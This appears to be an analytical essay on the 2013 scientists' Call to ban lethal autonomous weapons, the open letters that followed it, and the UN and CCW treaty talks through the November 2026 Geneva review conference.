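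Bishop and Nourbakhsh objected on moral grounds that better sensors would not have addressed. Bishop, a professor at Goldsmiths in London and the chair of AISB, found it "particularly repugnant" to automate the decision to kill, and thought that roboticists should help people in dangerous jobs such as clearing mines. Nourbakhsh, of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote that killer robots violated "clear moral principles" and that discussion had to replace development.

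Hendler worried that "ruthless dictators" would turn unfeeling machines on civilians, a danger the Call does not mention. He asked for laws on the "development and proper use" of the machines. Taken at face value, that is a request for regulation, since it assumes there is a proper use. This is hard to reconcile with his signing a demand to ban their development.

Hinton's statement exists in two versions. In the release that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and ICRAC both posted, he urged researchers to promote good applications of AI by supporting a ban. In another copy of the release on ICRAC's website, he opposes "the production of killer robots to terrorize people". That copy lists Bundy twice among the main signatories and lacks the total of 272, so it is probably an earlier draft that someone, perhaps Hinton himself, toned down.

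Hinton expresses no doubt in either version about what machines could recognise, though few signatories were better placed to judge. A year earlier, a neural network he built with two of his students had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. He may have had no such doubt, or he may just have been asked for two lines and written about something else.

Several less prominent signatories later became well known in debates about AI. Murray Shanahan, then at Imperial College London, has written widely on whether language models could be conscious. Joanna Bryson, who signed from Bath, is known for arguing that people should not treat robots as persons. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, is known for his work on robot ethics. Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg, later wrote about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who signed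 as a machine learning postdoc at Stanford, was lead author two years later on the paper that introduced diffusion models, the method behind many image generators.

### Hinton's later views

Hinton's position hardly changed in a decade. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he had suggested a global agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention might be a good first step against weaponised AI. He said that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. That October, according to Fortune (2023), he called on governments to commit to not building battlefield robots.

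He gave a more political reason in a public conversation with the US senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025. He argued that soldiers' deaths cause trouble at home, and that without them rich countries would lose one of the main barriers to invading small ones. NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers* reports that he worries about endless wars fought with expendable machines. This argument applies even if the machines can obey the law, because a perfectly accurate robot army would still make invasion politically easier.

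By June 2026 the war in Ukraine had made Geoffrey Hinton less sure. In an NBC News interview summarised in *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026), he said, "I think it's more complicated than I used to think," and called the situation "a mess". He said that Ukraine was surviving because of drones, and that it was hard to argue that one country should do without such technology when it had become integral to war.

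Hinton's two statements are in tension. He had feared that robots would help the strong invade the weak, but in Ukraine he saw the smaller country using drones to hold off the larger one. This example is a weaker argument against the Call than it looks because, by Çıtak's account, Hinton himself pointed out that humans piloted most of Ukraine's drones, and the Call would not have banned those. Drones that go on to choose targets alone are the harder cases, and Hinton does not seem to have said that he would now allow them.

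### What the signatures can prove

The 268 signatures show that a ban had serious supporters within AI and robotics. That mattered in 2013, when critics could easily have dismissed the idea as the work of activists influenced by science fiction. The signatures do not show that most researchers agreed, because ICRAC did not publish how many people it had approached or how many declined, and the petition gave opponents of a ban no way to register their view. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist as senior as many of the signatories, preferred a moratorium. Even Sarah Knuckey, who sometimes gave ICRAC legal advice, predicted in Just Security that other experts would argue strongly against the Call.

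The signatures also differ in how much they count as evidence. On the claim that robots could not identify targets accurately, a machine perception specialist's signature is much stronger evidence than a refrigeration engineer's. It is harder to find an expert on proportionality, because judging it requires knowledge of law and military operations as well as software. No signatory gave law as a profession, and the closest was a research fellow on a project called RoboLaw. The signatories were also predicting what robots were "likely to have in the foreseeable future", and knowing how a technology works today helps only modestly in predicting how it will work in ten years.

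Bishop and Nourbakhsh may well be right that machines should not decide to kill, but a professor of robotics has no more authority on that moral principle than anyone else. Engineers do have a different kind of influence, because armies need them to build the weapons. If enough of them refused, that would matter whatever the merits of their arguments. But the Call asks governments to act and contains no promise to refuse, so a signatory could have kept working for an arms company without breaking any commitment.

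Surveys are a better guide than signatures to what researchers think. Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported in 2021 that respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to other military work, particularly on logistics. The sample came from conference records rather than personal acquaintance, but people still chose whether to reply, and they replied years after the Call, when the subject was much better known. Opposing work on these weapons is also different from supporting a ban, since someone can think that colleagues should not build a weapon and still doubt that a treaty against it would work.

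## Later letters and the treaty talks, 2013 to 2026

Larger and more famous letters soon overshadowed the Call. Researchers, company founders and employees kept signing them until 2026. In the same years, diplomats slowly moved from a mandate to "discuss" autonomous weapons to a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument on them.

### The letters

The main letters on autonomous weapons, with the Call for comparison, are:

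| Date | Organiser | Signers | Demand | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | ICRAC | 268 engineers, computer scientists and others | Ban on developing and deploying weapons that decide by themselves to use violent force | Nobody named |
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 others by January 2016 | Ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Nobody named |
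| August 2017 | Toby Walsh, AI professor | 116 company founders | Protection from the weapons' dangers | Members of the CCW |
| May 2018 | ICRAC | Over 1,000 academics | Google to leave a Pentagon drone project and support a ban | Heads of Google and its parent company |
| July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | Over 2,000 people and 160 organisations | Laws against the weapons, plus a promise not to help make them | Governments, and the signers themselves |
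| February 2026 | AI company employees | Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI | Refusal to let the Pentagon use their models to kill without human oversight | Their own companies' leaders |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit focused on risks from powerful technologies, released its letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. Walsh, who taught in Sydney and had signed it, reprinted the text that day in The Conversation. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk got most of the attention, but the signatories also included Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, 21 of his staff, and more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The published totals separated researchers from other endorsers, whereas readers of the Call had to work out how many signatories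 were experts.

The demand was narrower than in 2013. The signatories excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. The word "offensive" presumably also excludes the Phalanx, the ship's gun that the Call would ban if read literally. Walsh wrote that armies could keep any defensive technology they liked. But the signatories did not define "offensive", and an army could easily describe an armed robot on a disputed border as defensive.

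The Call's signatories doubted that robots would be able to identify targets in the foreseeable future, whereas the 2015 signatories thought autonomous weapons were feasible within "years, not decades" and worried about what would happen if they worked. They argued that armies would mass-produce the weapons, which need no rare materials, and that the weapons would reach the black market as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". One use they listed was selectively killing members of an ethnic group, which requires a machine that can tell people apart fairly well. Ronald Arkin's argument that robots might one day aim better than soldiers is therefore a much weaker reply to the 2015 letter than to the Call.

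Walsh conceded that a ban would not stop the technology, since a few lines of code could turn a driverless car into a weapon. He expected a ban to work through stigma, as the ban on blinding lasers had. Doctors use the same laser technology to correct eyesight, but no arms manufacturer sells the weapon. Under a similar ban on autonomous weapons, terrorists would have to build their own because they could not buy any. The comparison is not very reassuring, because armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons may also already be on sale. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute described some as easy to buy or even make, including for criminal groups.

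In their 2017 letter, the founders asked the CCW's members to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, protect civilians from their misuse and find a way to keep everyone safe from them. A government could agree to all three requests and then offer a voluntary code of conduct. The founders did not ask for a ban in the letter, but newspapers reported it as another call for one. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* does so in its headline, but its text describes the letter as "more circumspect" and attributes the demand for a ban to the accompanying press release.

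ICRAC's own next letter, in May 2018, was to Google. Several thousand Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and ICRAC gathered academics to support them. Lucy Suchman, who had signed the Call, wrote the letter with Peter Asaro and Lilly Irani, a scholar of technology in San Diego. They asked Google to end its Maven contract, stop developing military technology, promise not to work on autonomous weapons, and support a ban on them. Maven was outside the scope of the Call because people still decided whom the drones attacked. With this letter, ICRAC returned to the subject of remote-controlled weapons, which it had left out in 2013.

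Google announced within weeks that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Its employees probably deserve most of the credit, because some had resigned over the project. In February 2025 the company removed the ban on weapons work from its principles.

The Future of Life Institute's pledge of July 2018 committed its signers to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Call had included no commitment about the signers' own work. ICRAC had asked Google for a promise in nearly the same words two months before the pledge. Google DeepMind signed the pledge, but nobody could enforce it, and DeepMind's parent company's change of policy in 2025 shows that a subsidiary's promise may do little to bind the rest of a business.

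The most important recent letter came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI then published *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse the same uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but said such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His position is close to the Call's doubts about the technology, but it leaves out the Call's final statement that decisions about violent force must not be delegated to machines, so it supports a moratorium at most.

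In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on limits for AI in general by the end of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, and its organisers gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example of a possible limit.

Only ICRAC's 2018 letter follows directly from the Call, since the two had the same organiser and shared a main signatory. The 2015 and 2017 letters and the pledge form a separate group, linked by Walsh and the Future of Life Institute. Suchman also signed the 2015 letter, but one shared name among thousands is weak evidence that the letter grew out of the Call. The employees in 2026 were responding to a contract dispute and did not need the Call as a precedent.

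### From discussion to a draft

In November 2013, the CCW's members agreed only to an informal meeting of experts to discuss the weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

Eighty-seven countries took part in the first meeting, in May 2014. Noel Sharkey debated Arkin on whether the weapons could comply with the law of war, and Asaro spoke on the morality of leaving the decision to kill to machines. Five participants asked for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Many others, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, stressed meaningful human control, while the United States preferred "appropriate" human involvement. Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of the weapons' advantages, but no country vigorously defended them.

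Two days after the meeting ended, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the group had achieved the first part of its mission, which was to get governments talking. That claim was fair, but he left out three of the mission statement's five points when he quoted it, including the limits on remote-controlled vehicles, which governments were not discussing.

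In 2016 the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which first met in November 2017. Its mandates stayed short and vague until 2023, when it received three years to work out, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines work on the same text. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the group's first three-year mandate.

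The Dutch chair kept revising a "rolling text" of these elements. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Magnus Løvold reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that this consensus came at the expense of widely supported provisions, which Russian and American representatives deleted or weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he also cites a person familiar with the talks who told the Washington Post much the same.

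### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and a second on 2 December 2024, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and 18 other states then tabled the General Assembly draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed in committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it, having supported the earlier resolutions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for the 2026 resolution on 29 October.

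These majorities are impressive, but a state could vote for the early resolutions, which called for a report by the Secretary-General and consultations in New York, without wanting a ban or even a treaty. The number of yes votes has also hardly grown from the 164 cast at the committee stage in 2023. The votes do show that a small group of states is causing the deadlock in Geneva.

### A smaller prohibition and more rules

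The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, wanted a comprehensive ban in 2013 but later changed its demand. In late 2019 it published the elements of a treaty that would impose a general duty to keep meaningful human control, prohibit only weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. The Red Cross reached a similar position in 2021, and by 2026 the Campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, was asking states to "prohibit and regulate these weapons".

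The new demand works much better for the cases that are difficult under the Call. A navy could keep the Phalanx, with limits on when and where its crew uses automatic mode. A quadcopter that hunts people would be illegal even if it never hit the wrong person. The radar-hunting Harpy would probably need limits on the area and duration of its search, so that its operators could know what else was there. But diplomats can bargain over every one of these limits, whereas a complete ban leaves less to negotiate once states accept it.

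### Geneva, November 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, on 16–21 November, was the obvious occasion. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol (the CCW's term for a treaty on particular weapons) by the end of that year. They did not specify which weapons to prohibit. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

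Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority favored the slower timetable, which would complete a protocol by 2028, and that only about a dozen states favored the one-year deadline.

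None of this could decide the matter, because the CCW's 128 members work by consensus. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to Politico's account, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally to get around its veto. Egypt's delegation, from one of the five states that had asked for a ban in 2014, ended the week shouting at the chair over the exclusion of non-members. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

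Opponents of a treaty argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had made the same case in 2013, and it is a respectable one. Military interest surely matters too. ABC News reported that Russia obstructed the talks because it wanted fewer limits on developing the weapons, and that the United States wanted the same. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

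Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France, which had brought the subject to the CCW in 2013, wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

Løvold followed the wording as it weakened on the last night. The original proposal's "protocol" became a partly binding instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then that phrase was removed. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

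The members adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law, with a report from government experts due in 2028. The mandate does not guarantee that the instrument will be binding. The Guardian called the outcome a collapse, but Reuters' headline, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), presented it as an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

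Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is roughly true of Russia, but the United States had asked for five more years of talks and optional guidelines. It got two years, with the form of the result left open. The mandate is also slightly stronger than the 2023 mandate, under which states agreed to formulate only the elements of an instrument. But any member can still veto the result, and two more years of talks will be of little use to the majority if one state refuses again in 2028.

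Supporters could take the talks outside the CCW, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. They could probably do so here, but Russia and the United States would be free to stay out. If they did, the treaty would have to influence them through stigma, much as Walsh had hoped in 2015.

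### What the Call contributed

It is hard to find any decision that the Call changed. France was already preparing its proposal when ICRAC released the signatories' names, and most governments that took an interest in 2013 had done so before then.

People who might have credited the Call mostly credited other efforts. In his May 2014 announcement, Sharkey wrote that the Campaign's call for a pre-emptive ban had become central to the international debate, but he did not mention the scientists' Call, which he had spent months promoting. The Campaign did not mention the Call either when it welcomed the 2015 letter. A history of the diplomacy by SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, names special rapporteurs and civil society as the first to raise concerns publicly. ICRAC's members share that credit as part of civil society, but they had raised their concerns well before October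 2013. No diplomat seems to have said publicly that the Call changed a government's position.

The phrase that diplomats took up in the talks, "meaningful human control", came from Richard Moyes and Article 36 and does not appear in the Call. The Red Cross now uses an argument very like the Call's last sentence. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR in November 2026 that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". But ICRAC had written in 2009 that machines should not decide to kill people, and others held the view independently, so the resemblance does not show that the Call spread the argument.

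The Call probably made a modest contribution by letting campaigners tell diplomats, in the weeks before the CCW's decision, that hundreds of technical people shared their doubts. This may have reassured some delegations that the subject was not science fiction. From July 2015, campaigners could instead cite a letter signed by over ten times as many researchers.
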